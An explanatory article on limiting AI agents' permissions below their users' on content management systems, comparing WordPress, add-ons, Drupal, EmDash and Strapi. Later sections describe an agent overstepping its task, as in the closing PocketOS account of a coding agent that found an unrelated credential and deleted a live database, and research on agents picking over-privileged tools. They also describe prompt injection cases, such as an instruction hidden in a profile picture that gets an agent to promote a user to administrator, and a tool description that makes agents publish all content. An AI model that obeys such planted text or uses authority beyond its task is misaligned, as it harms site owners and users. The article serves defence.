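# Giving AI agents less authority than the users they serve on a content management system

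## What does it mean for an agent to have less authority than its user?

A content management system (CMS), such as WordPress or Drupal, is software for writing, editing, publishing and administering a website. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, and people now connect agents to their websites to do editorial and maintenance work. An agent that enters a CMS through a person's account often receives all of that person's rights, and the person is often an administrator, who can do almost anything on the site. The alternative is to treat the person's rights as an upper limit and give the agent only the rights it needs for its task. Most of the ideas behind this approach are decades older than language models.

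### Permissions, roles and logins

A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation in the CMS. WordPress calls permissions "capabilities" and names each one. For example, `edit_others_posts` is the right to edit articles ("posts") that other people wrote. Assigning dozens of permissions separately to every new colleague would be tedious, so a CMS bundles them into roles. WordPress's documentation, *Roles and Capabilities*, describes six ready-made roles. Site owners can alter these roles or add new ones.

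In WordPress, an author can write and publish his own articles, and his role has seven permissions, including `publish_posts` and `edit_published_posts`. An editor has 26, which also cover other people's work (`edit_others_posts`, `delete_others_posts`), comments and categories. An administrator has 52 on a single-site installation, and many of the additional ones have little to do with articles. She can change the site's settings (`manage_options`), add new program code (`install_plugins`) and remove her colleagues' accounts (`delete_users`). WordPress advises against reading the roles as ranks, since they describe responsibilities, but an administrator still controls the software and the other users as well as the text.

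Before the CMS can apply any of these rights, it needs authentication, which establishes who is making a request, usually with a username and password. Authorization then decides what that request may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial paper that researchers on AI agents still cite, distinguishes the two in its glossary. They are easy to confuse because authorization follows so quickly after a human user logs in. The CMS looks up her role and refers back to it in every later check.

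### An agent and 40 articles

A language model on its own can only produce text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes office work in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one at a time. With tools, the model can carry out the steps itself. A tool is one operation that a system lets an agent call, such as "update article", together with a description of what it does and which inputs it takes. The agent's model picks a tool, fills in the inputs, and uses the result to choose its next step. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents from traditional software by these choices. Traditional software follows rules that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent decides as it goes and may take different actions when given the same instruction again.

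The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to make this connection. One side runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools. The AI application on the other side reads the list and calls the tools it needs, so developers don't have to build a separate connector for every pairing of application and website. The project's announcement of its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. That figure includes automated downloads, so it indicates how widely the protocol has spread among developers, not how many agents are running. South notes that the first design of MCP did not include authentication, which its developers took up after feedback from the community.

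Suppose 40 published articles on a WordPress site, by various authors, contain broken links, and the site's administrator asks an agent to fix them before 17:00. Here is how her authority compares with what the job requires.

| | What the administrator may do | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Edit, publish or delete any article on the site | Read and change 40 published articles |
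| Parts of an article | Change all of it, and insert JavaScript code (`unfiltered_html`) | Replace the addresses in broken links |
| Users | Create, promote and delete accounts | Nothing |
| Plugins and themes | Install, edit and delete them | Nothing |
| Site settings | Change them | Nothing |
| Site content as a whole | Export and import it | Nothing |
| Duration | As long as she keeps her role | Until 17:00 |

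The job needs about four of her 52 WordPress permissions: `read`, `edit_posts`, `edit_published_posts` and `edit_others_posts`. Even these four are too broad, because together they allow changes to every part of every published article on the site. WordPress has no permission that can specify 40 particular articles, link addresses or a five o'clock limit. Giving the agent an editor's account would remove its access to plugins and user accounts but still let it delete everyone's articles. A custom role could limit it to the four permissions, which would still allow edits beyond the job.

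### Least privilege, and why roles took its place

The principle of least privilege is the standard for judging this gap. Saltzer and Schroeder write that a program, like a user, "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Because the principle applies to programs as well as users, an agent should not automatically get all of its user's privileges. Its privileges should depend on the job it is doing, which is narrower than the user's position in the organisation.

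Their main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. An agent that misunderstands its instructions and has only editing rights may spoil some articles, but it can't delete the accounts of the people who would repair them. Their second reason was that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine if few programs had it.

Organisations have mostly applied the principle of least privilege to positions rather than individual tasks. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list. The airline withholds the list from reservation staff so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Dividing authority by role suits people who do much the same work every day. *Users*, in WordPress's developer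 handbook, likewise claims adherence to least privilege when it describes roles.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) says that organisations set permissions by role rather than by task because changing a person's permissions for each new task takes staff time and coordination. Somebody has to request the change and somebody else has to approve it, while the colleague waits. Organisations therefore accepted permissions that were too broad for any single task so that they would not have to keep revising them. Noyan argues that agents are different because an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, so a program could work out the permissions when somebody assigns the work. Whether it would do so correctly is an empirical matter, but lack of staff time is a weaker reason for broad permissions with an agent than with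 a person.

Official guidance has moved in the same direction. In a report on managing the risks of agents, which came from an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define least privilege as giving an agent only the privileges it needs for its current task and context, and adjusting them as the task changes. They describe the principle as one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus and cite bodies in Singapore, the United States and China. Recommendations from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology even rule out administrator privileges for agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is yet enforceable regulation. Agreement among guidance documents is also poor evidence of what website owners do.

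### The confused deputy

Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has, but not whose authority it is using at a given moment, which is an old problem in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this problem with a story, true in its essentials, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted the compiler to record which language features people used in a statistics file in that directory, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked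 whether the compiler had the right to write there, found the license, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the user's rights, and no way to specify which applied to which file, so a user could use the license just by typing a file name. It is hard to say which part was broken, because the operating system's check was accurate and the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. On Hardy's diagnosis, the code became wrong only when somebody added the license. Programming the compiler to refuse the billing file by name would not have helped much, since SYSX held other sensitive files and some users might have had a legitimate reason to send output there.

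Hardy proposed replacing the file name with a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user without such a reference to the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. He called these references capabilities, in the older sense that Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket. The term can mislead WordPress users, because a capability in WordPress is a named permission and works quite differently.

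An agent with an administrator's rights is in the same position as Hardy's compiler whenever someone else's text can influence what it does. A WordPress contributor can write drafts but not publish them. If he puts a sentence in a draft and the agent mistakes it for an instruction (an attack known as prompt injection), the agent may use the administrator's authority to publish what he could not. The agent is, if anything, more exposed than the compiler, because it takes direction from free text, while the compiler took one file name from a fixed place in a command. The compiler's license also covered a whole directory, although the statistics needed only one file. An agent with narrower authority, such as one that could change only the link addresses in 40 articles, might still be deceived, but the deceiver could change only those links.

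### Impersonation and delegation

To give an agent less authority than its user, the CMS needs to tell the agent's requests from the user's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging one security token for another, distinguishes two ways for one party, A, to act for another, B. Under impersonation, A has all of B's rights within some defined context, and a system that receives A's request can't distinguish A from B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and openly acts as B's representative, with whichever rights B has passed on.

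Whose name an agent acts under is a separate matter from how much authority it has, since Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation with a limited scope or duration. In the plain case of impersonation on a CMS, the agent acts under the administrator's name with all 52 of her permissions. The site's history then shows her as the editor of all 40 articles. If a forty-first article loses two paragraphs at half past six, the history shows her name there too, and her colleagues can't tell from it whether she or the agent cut them. Delegation would record that the agent acted on the administrator's behalf, and it would give the agent only a stated part of her rights.

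South reports that agents often act in ways that can't be distinguished from their users' own actions, and argues that delegation should replace this impersonation, mainly because impersonation leaves nobody clearly accountable. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) write that the receiving system should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the agent has permission for the actions it attempts.

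They also give a hypothetical example from medicine. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal has no sign that the login isn't from a physician, so it opens all the patient records, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and attaches a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. No one attacked the system, but the valid login led the portal to treat the agent as a physician.

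Technical standards for delegation are still unfinished. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft by one independent engineer, argues that existing specifications supply useful parts but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person. A CMS developer who wants to record that relationship properly therefore has to design part of the method.

The same gap appears on the administrator's website. Her login establishes who she is and, through her role, the most she may do. This limit, the user ceiling, also applies to any agent acting for her, since she can't pass on a right she lacks. But her login doesn't determine how much of that authority a particular agent should have at a given time.

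An agent with the administrator's login can edit articles, delete accounts and install plugins because she is entitled to do all of these herself. Her permissions set a ceiling on what the agent can do, but they don't confine it to her request, which was to get the links working in 40 articles. When a person clicks "delete" in a conventional interface, the click is good evidence of what she wants, a point that South makes about structured inputs in general. "Fix the broken links" is much looser, and the agent has to work out what the request covers. If it wrongly concludes that it should delete an account, the CMS receives a valid deletion request from a valid administrator and has no grounds to refuse it. To refuse, the CMS would need a second decision, separate from the login, that sets a smaller limit for the agent and applies alongside the ceiling.

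## What access does an agent get when it is connected to a CMS today?

An agent that connects to WordPress with its user's password gets that user's permissions, because every permission check is based on the account that logged in. WordPress itself doesn't set a lower limit for the agent. Several add-ons do, and some other CMSs have such a limit built in. Based on their makers' descriptions, however, none would limit the link-fixing agent to its 40 articles and enforce its five o'clock deadline.

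### From an ability to an agent's request

WordPress 6.9 introduced the Abilities API, a common way for WordPress and its plugins to declare what they can do. *From Abilities to AI Agents*, a February 2026 tutorial on the WordPress Developer Blog, explains how an agent can use these declarations. A developer registers an ability under a unique name, describes its inputs and outputs, and supplies two functions. The `execute_callback` performs the action, such as changing an article, and the `permission_callback` checks whether the action is allowed.

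Version 6.9 came with only three abilities, which return information about the site, the logged-in user and the technical environment. A plugin or the site's own developer therefore has to provide an "update article" ability for the agent with the 40 articles.

The site also needs the MCP Adapter, an official add-on that turns abilities into MCP tools. Installing it creates a default server with three tools: one lists the available abilities, one describes a chosen ability, and one runs it. An ability appears on this server only if its registration marks it as public for MCP. A developer can also build a separate server and list its abilities by name, in which case they don't need the mark. The people who run the site can therefore choose which operations an agent finds there, but the login determines whose permissions the agent uses.

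If the AI application runs on the same computer as the site, its configuration names a WordPress user, and the adapter acts as that user. For a site on the public internet, the configuration usually holds a username and an application password, a separate password that a user creates for one outside program. In both cases, WordPress treats the agent's requests as requests from that user.

Suppose an agent connects with an application password that the administrator created under her own account. The agent asks for the list of abilities, picks "update article" and calls the tool that runs it. Because the password belongs to the administrator, the permission callback checks whether she may edit other people's articles. She may, so WordPress updates the article. If another plugin has exposed an ability that deletes accounts, its callback checks for the `delete_users` permission, which she also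 has. Neither check depends on whether a person or an agent made the request.

How well a callback protects the site also depends on how well its developer wrote it. The tutorial advises developers to test for the minimum permission an ability needs, and to avoid using `__return_true`, a function that approves everyone, for destructive operations. Even WordPress's own developers can leave a check out. Search Engine Journal's *WordPress 7.2 Arrives Dec. 8* reports that in November 2026 they withdrew a planned feature for storing credentials. Most objections concerned its design, but one contributor had also found that it defined permissions for managing credentials and never checked them when a program stored one.

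Hiding an ability from the MCP server doesn't change what the application password permits. The password also works on WordPress's REST API, the general interface that outside programs use to read and change a site. When WordPress developers proposed these passwords in 2020, they showed how easy this was with a one-line command that changes an article's title. The tutorial has users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, save the connection details, which can include the application password, in a file in their home or project directory. An agent that can read that file and send web requests could bypass the MCP server's list of tools.

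The tutorial recommends creating a dedicated user with limited permissions for MCP, especially on live sites, but its sample configurations log in as an administrator. The template for a public site has `{admin_user}` where the username goes, and the completed examples use an account called `admin`. Those examples connect to a local test site, where an accident would do little harm. But a reader who fills in the public template as written gives the agent full administrator access.

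Giving the agent its own account, as advised, separates its changes from the administrator's in the site's history, but the account's role would still allow more access than the job requires.

### Why an application password carries no scope

If each password could be limited to certain permissions, the administrator could give each program less access than she has without creating another account. WordPress's developers planned for this when they added application passwords in version 5.6, in 2020.

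The more pressing problem at the time was that outside programs had no good way to log in to WordPress. The REST API had been part of WordPress since December 2015, but it accepted only the login cookies that browsers use. Developers of WordPress's mobile apps had resorted to storing users' main passwords and imitating a browser session.

One candidate was OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve a program's access in her browser, after which the program receives a token. OAuth often requires a program to register in advance, which is awkward for WordPress because every site is separate. A site owner who wanted to connect a phone app would have had to register the app on her site, copy secret keys to the phone, and return to the site to approve the connection. A central register of apps would have shortened the procedure, but somebody would have had to build and maintain it. According to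 the 2020 proposal, several versions of OAuth came up over the years and none gained enough support.

A user can connect a program to the CMS with an application password. She names the program on her profile page and gets a 24-character password, which the program sends with each request. The password lets the program do anything she can do. She can see when it was last used and from which IP address, and she can revoke it without affecting her other programs.

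In their note on version 5.6, the developers wrote that they expected future versions to let users limit what a password could do, and they described several options they were considering. A password might work on only some sites in a network, or cover articles and comments but not plugins, themes or users. It might also carry a lower role than its owner's, so that an editor could create a password with only an author's permissions. That would already have made the user's rights the upper limit on the program's rights. The developers planned to test these limits in plugins before proposing them for WordPress itself.

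Later work on application passwords has mostly concerned other matters, such as who may manage them. In *Add fine grained capabilities for managing app passwords*, TimothyBlynJacobs proposed separate permissions for creating, listing, editing and deleting the passwords, and WordPress 5.7 included these. The permissions do not affect what a program may do with a password.

Expiry has come closer to adoption. In 2021 the developer mboynes asked for an optional expiry date in *Application Passwords Expiration*. He had been writing the date into the password's name instead. TimothyBlynJacobs replied that the team had left out expiring credentials to keep the first version as simple as possible. He supported adding an expiry date, partly because a user might abandon a set-up halfway and leave a working password behind.

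The discussion then stopped for more than four years. Early in 2026, another developer reported that a client wanted expiry dates to be mandatory because its passwords were being given to AI agents. A patch followed, and in September a core developer assigned the request to version 7.2. Testing exposed basic faults. The form accepted dates in the past, and a tester in Melbourne time who picked 28 September got an expiry date of 27 September. A second patch in October offered 7, 30 or 90 days, a custom date or no expiry, with 30 days as the default. Review was still under way in late October.

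### What has changed since WordPress 7.0

WordPress 7.0 added more support for AI but no scoped authorization. It was released on 20 May 2026, according to the WordPress Developer Blog's *What's new for developers? (June 2026)*. Its new Connectors screen lets site owners manage their credentials for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Keep WordPress Safe When Using Application Passwords and AI Tools*, a guide from the plugin company PublishPress, notes that site owners can't use the screen to set what those services may do inside WordPress. For version 7.1, jorgefilipecosta, in *Connectors API*, added application passwords as a login method for connectors. This extends the use of application passwords without narrowing the access they give.

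In July, WordPress' *Merge Proposal* (2026) described planned abilities that read a site's settings, content and users, so that agents could understand a standard installation. These abilities became part of version 7.2, due on 8 December 2026. TecAdmin's *WordPress 7.2* (2026) describes a test of the 1 December release candidate, made after the feature list was final. The test site had six core abilities, the three from version 6.9 and the three new ones, none of which changes an article.

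The new release also lets an ability declare `required_capabilities`, the permissions its caller needs. WordPress assigns permissions to users, so this also checks the account rather than the agent. Developers can separately set flags that make an ability visible to AI agents and other programs. Search Engine Journal quotes the documentation: "Exposure flags do not grant execution permission." For example, the ability that queries content requires a login and checks whether the user may read the articles it returns.

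TecAdmin's list of new features in WordPress 7.2 includes neither scopes nor expiry dates for application passwords, so the release does not appear to include the expiry patch. An administrator who connects an agent with her own application password therefore still gives it all of her permissions for as long as the password exists.

### Add-ons that narrow the access

Plugin makers have meanwhile built some of the scopes that WordPress's developers planned. One example is *Mandate App Security*, made by Shield Security. An administrator selects one of a user's application passwords and the permissions it may use. When a request uses that password, Mandate removes all other permissions for that request. It can't add a permission that the user's roles lack, and it doesn't affect her browser sessions. For the link-fixing job, the administrator could allow only the four permissions it needs and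 keep the agent away from plugins, settings and accounts, even though it logs in as the user.

The Mandate plugin limits a password to certain kinds of operation, so the product's website, *Least Privilege for WordPress AI Access*, overstates when it advertises access "limited to the job at hand". Shield Security acknowledges elsewhere that Mandate can't restrict a password to specific articles. The administrator also can't make a password expire at a set time, such as 17:00, because Mandate only accepts an expiry date and the password remains valid through that day.

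With the Mandate plugin, a password keeps all of its owner's permissions until somebody saves a scope for it. The owner can later widen that scope, up to their own permissions, unless an administrator has locked it. On networks of sites, Mandate doesn't support scopes for super administrators, who control the whole network and whose passwords most need limiting.

Version 2.45 of PublishPress Capabilities, a plugin for creating and customising roles, added a similar control. Once an administrator enables it in the settings, she can edit an application password's permissions much as she would edit a role's. PublishPress gives the examples of a password that can edit posts but not pages, and one that can write drafts but not publish them, so that a person reviews new text before it goes live. This review protects the 40 articles less because they are already public, and an agent that may edit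 published articles can change what visitors read without publishing anything new. The PublishPress guide doesn't describe a way to limit access to individual articles or set an expiry date.

An application password that an editor creates gives an AI tool an editor's permissions, as PublishPress states in its guide. The company exaggerates in its release note for version 2.45, where it warns that any AI tool with an application password becomes an administrator.

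*Agent Abilities for MCP* limits the agent's tools instead of the password. It supplies 153 abilities, 83 for WordPress itself and 70 for other plugins, such as the online shop WooCommerce. All are off until an administrator enables them. If the administrator enabled only reading and updating posts, the link-fixing agent would have no tool for deleting accounts, whatever its user's role. A read-only mode disables every ability that writes. The plugin also checks the user's permissions on each call and keeps a log of calls, including refused ones, that records the names of arguments but not their values.

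Whether the agent holds a key equivalent to an administrator's depends on how the user connects it, although the plugin's makers claim it never does. On the route they call simplest, the user approves the agent through OAuth in her browser, and the agent then acts as her account. If she is an administrator, the agent has her permissions for every ability she has enabled, and the approval screen warns her of this. According to the makers' notes on version 1.5.0, the scope an AI application requests during this approval doesn't limit what its token can do.

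The OAuth token works only on the plugin's own MCP server, but an application password works on the whole site. The plugin's makers acknowledge that their tool list and log don't cover requests outside that server. For connections that use an application password, they recommend a dedicated account with few permissions, which the plugin can create. That account and its password remain if the administrator uninstalls the plugin.

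The plugin's change log also shows how hard it is to write a correct check for each ability. Before version 1.4.2, an agent that asked to create a draft published the article instead. A contributor's agent could schedule an article for publication, although contributors may not publish. Until version 1.5.0, an agent with permission to manage a WooCommerce shop could read the email address and phone number of any user, including administrators. The makers have corrected these faults, which occurred even though permission control is the plugin's main selling point.

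More such plugins are appearing. Boydston (2026), for example, advertises that *BotCreds Agent Access* also gives each agent a separate, scoped application password. The evidence for what these plugins prevent comes from their makers' descriptions, not from independent tests.

### Drupal, EmDash and Strapi

Drupal's agents can run inside the CMS, for example behind a chatbot, with the permissions of the person chatting. In *Allow agents to have permissions, user or a role*, a request in the project's public tracker, marcus_johansson warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to misuse a broad tool with that person's permissions.

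Agents that run on a schedule may lack the permissions they need, because Drupal runs them as the anonymous user, the account for visitors who haven't logged in. The same agent can have an administrator's authority when an administrator uses it and only a visitor's when it runs on a schedule. The request proposes giving agents their own permissions and combining them with the user's, but leaves open what form the agents' permissions should take.

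EmDash, a CMS with a built-in MCP server, attaches scopes to an agent's token. In May 2026, EmDash's *MCP Server Reference* listed seven scopes. Six of them give separate read and write access to content, media files and the schema, which is EmDash's term for the structure of the content. The seventh, `admin`, covers every operation. The link-fixing agent would need `content:read` and `content:write`, and with only those it couldn't alter media files or the schema. But `content:write` also covers publishing and deletion, and it can't be limited to particular articles, so an agent allowed to fix a link can also move any article to the trash and then permanently delete it.

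EmDash also sets minimum roles for some operations. A user must be at least an editor to read the schema and an administrator to change it. EmDash sets no minimum role for content and relies on the scopes, so granting broad scopes matters more there. Its personal access tokens are "long-lived", and the reference gives no default expiry. Connecting through a browser session instead of a token gives the full access of the user's role, although EmDash's documentation describes this as impractical for outside agents.

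Strapi, an open-source CMS, comes closest to what is needed to give agents less authority than their users. Strapi's *MCP Server Security Best Practices* (2026) says that each agent logs in with an admin token, which belongs to a user and can't exceed her permissions. If she loses a permission, her tokens lose it too. Within those limits, she can restrict a token to certain content types, actions, fields and languages. The agent sees only the tools and fields that its token allows, and Strapi checks access again for the specific document in each request.

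For the broken links, the administrator could create a token that reads and updates only the main text of articles, and reserve publishing for herself. The agent couldn't change titles or delete anything. It could still rewrite the whole text of any article, because Strapi's documentation describes no way to select only 40 of them or to allow changes only to link addresses. The two built-in conditions for individual documents depend on who created the document, so they don't help when the articles have different authors.

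A careless user could also miss most of these controls. When she selects a type of content, Strapi allows every action on every field of that type by default, so a new token for articles may include deletion and publishing. A token can last 7, 30 or 90 days or indefinitely, and even the shortest option would outlast the link-fixing job by nearly a week. Strapi's log can distinguish an agent's changes from a person's, but only customers on the Enterprise plan have access to it.

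The WordPress add-ons have separate rows in this comparison because a site has their limits only if somebody installs and configures them.

| System | Whose permissions apply | Can they be narrower for one agent? | Default expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress with an application password | The user who created the password | Only through a separate account with a lower role | None |
| WordPress with Mandate | The same user, minus the permissions outside the saved scope | Yes, by permission for each password | None, unless somebody sets a date |
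| WordPress with PublishPress Capabilities 2.45 | The same user, minus the permissions blocked for that password | Yes, by permission and type of content for each password | None in its guide |
| WordPress with Agent Abilities for MCP | The connected user, for enabled abilities only | By choosing the tools, or through a separate account | None for application passwords; no OAuth default in its listing |
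| Drupal | The person using the agent, or the anonymous user on a schedule | Not yet; a proposal is under discussion | None in the proposal |
| EmDash | The token's scopes, plus minimum roles for schema operations | Yes, by seven broad scopes | None in its reference; personal tokens are "long-lived" |
| Strapi | The token's owner, minus whatever she withholds from the token | Yes, by content type, action, field and language | No stated default; 7, 30 or 90 days or unlimited |

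## Why should an agent not be treated as a trusted administrator?

An administrator who connects an agent with her own password trusts it with everything the site's owner trusts her with. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. An administrator's permissions are reasonably safe with someone who can tell instructions from content, notice an odd request and answer for the result.
2. An agent reads text and images that strangers supplied, and it sometimes follows instructions it finds there.
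3. Rules in an agent's prompt, the text that tells it how to behave, make misuse of its permissions less likely but can't rule it out.
4. An agent works faster than anyone can review.

If these claims are true, an agent with an administrator's login has her power without the judgement that justified giving it to her. The argument holds even if agents are neither malicious nor especially unreliable.

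### What the administrator role assumes

An administrator spends much of her day reading things that other people wrote. If a visitor leaves a comment asking for an administrator's account, she has permission to give him one, but she deletes the comment because she knows it isn't an order from her employer. WordPress has no rule against obeying comments and never needed one, because administrators know this. If she did promote the visitor, her employer could ask her why and could dismiss her. A permission check establishes only that her account may change roles, not that she has good judgment or can be held accountable.

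Drupal's *Security Considerations*, part of the documentation for that CMS's AI agents, calls an agent "the ultimate yes man" and warns that it may take steps no person would consider. In one example, a user asks an agent to publish a single secret article. The agent has no tool for publishing one article, but it can edit content types, Drupal's templates for each kind of content. It changes a setting on the article's content type, and Drupal then publishes every new item of that type. The agent stays within its permissions and the tool works correctly. A person might find the same setting, but would probably wonder why publishing one article meant changing a setting for all future ones.

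### The profile picture

A language model receives the user's request and the material the agent is working on as one body of input. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but the model has to infer which is which, and it can get this wrong. Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker can type his instruction into the chat, which is a direct attack, or put it in something the agent will read later, which is an indirect one.

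On a website, malicious instructions could be in a comment, an uploaded document or a contributor's draft. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script that a browser agent loads as a possible source of them. Even an agent that fixes broken links is exposed, since it has to open outside pages to check the links.

Drupal's documentation describes an agent with three tools, which fetch a user's profile, look at a user's picture and set a user's permissions. Only administrators can use the agent. One administrator asks it to describe a user's picture, and the agent describes it correctly. But the picture also contains a written instruction to make that user an administrator, and the agent carries it out without her knowledge. Drupal links to a demonstration of the attack but doesn't claim that it happened on a live site.

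Here is what the permission checks would have covered, assuming that the site's developer had set them up properly:

| What the agent does | What Drupal checks | Result | Did she ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the profile | May the administrator view it? | Yes | Yes |
| Opens the picture | May the administrator view it? | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the user's role | May the administrator change roles? | Yes | No |

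Each check gives the correct result. The attacker couldn't have changed his own role, so he used the administrator's authority through her agent, much as Hardy's Tymshare user reached the billing file through the compiler. More careful permissions on the role-changing tool wouldn't have helped, because she was entitled to use it. Drupal recommends that an agent with a high-privilege tool do only that one job. An agent that could only look at profiles and pictures might be fooled by the same picture, but it couldn't promote anyone.

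A similar attack has reportedly worked on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a report that an instruction planted in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. The paper discusses a kind of access token that opens every project its owner can reach, and notes that a token limited to reading the one public project would have prevented the attack.

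An agent can also receive instructions through the tools it uses. In an example from Drupal, the developer of an outside tool for sending chat messages releases an update that changes the tool's description. The new description includes an instruction for any agent that reads it to publish all the content on the site, and the agent does so. Because of such risks, Drupal advised in June 2025 against using MCP tools on critical websites.

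### How often prompt injection succeeds

Most of the published figures come from the companies that build the models or from contests they support. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people tried 272,000 attacks on 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the total, and every model failed at least occasionally. The security company Gray Swan has continued to hold these contests, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

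Some models in the competition are now old. More recent figures come from three news reports on the developers' own publications. VentureBeat covered Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covered GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
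|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | Public competition | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of attempts | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | None in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% for a single attempt; 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
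| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | None in 129 scenarios | The Decoder |

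The tests differ too much to be used to rank the models. But Claude Opus 4.6 resisted completely in one setting and failed often in another, so a good result in one kind of work is weak evidence about how a model will do in another. None of these reports describes a test on a CMS.

An attacker can also try many times. He can leave 200 comments on a public website for free, and only one has to work. If the agent that reads them has an administrator's login, that one comment can get him his own administrator account, which he can then use without the agent.

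### Choosing a stronger tool than the job needs

An agent can also use more authority than its task requires when nobody is attacking it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as business, health care and media. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three have more power than necessary, for example because they skip an approval step or expose extra data.

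To test how agents respond to errors, the researchers made the ordinary tools fail temporarily at first, for example with a lost connection. The agent could try again, switch to another tool or stop. The researchers counted the scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns and before trying every ordinary tool.

Six of the 11 models picked a powerful tool in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rates ran from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The problem got worse when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it did so in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 more after trying two.

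Yang and colleagues also tested whether training a model to refuse harmful requests would reduce its over-privileged choices. On a separate safety test, this training cut the harm score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The tasks used to measure those choices were harmless, and learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily teach a model to use only the privileges a harmless task needs.

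These percentages don't predict how often an agent would overreach on a real website, where it would rarely have six interchangeable tools, three of them broken. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) also repeated the experiment on three small models without the tool failures. Two of them, from the Qwen3 family, then used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. But temporary errors are common on websites. If "update article" times out on the twelfth of the 40 articles, an agent with an administrator's login may well have a more powerful tool to try.

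### Rules in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to use no more authority than it needs, and Parkinson and colleagues found that this helps. They instructed eight models to use the minimum permissions and to retry at the same level after a failure. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, this cut the rate of over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 9.9%. When they also labelled each tool with its level of privilege, the rate fell to 2.9%.

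That measure excludes cases in which the agent tried every ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although a second try would have worked. With those cases included, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 77.2% of scenarios with neither the instruction nor the labels, and in 39.3% with both. GPT-5.2's rate was much lower, falling from 16.0% to 2.4%.

In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B was asked to publish a single article. After an error, it went straight to a powerful tool. With the labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools before turning to a powerful one. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and published the article. The researchers recommend visible labels as an easy addition to enforced limits, but warn against relying on labels alone.

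Drupal says that an agent's instructions should "never ever under any circumstances be used as a security measure". Its reason is that a model's output varies, so an attacker whose request fails can send it another hundred times in case one attempt works.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database even though it had written rules for its agent. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relates the account that PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted in April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem during a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the recent backups, because Railway kept them in the same place.

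The agent had searched for a credential that would let it do this and, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know that it also allowed deletions and everything else Railway's interface could do. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

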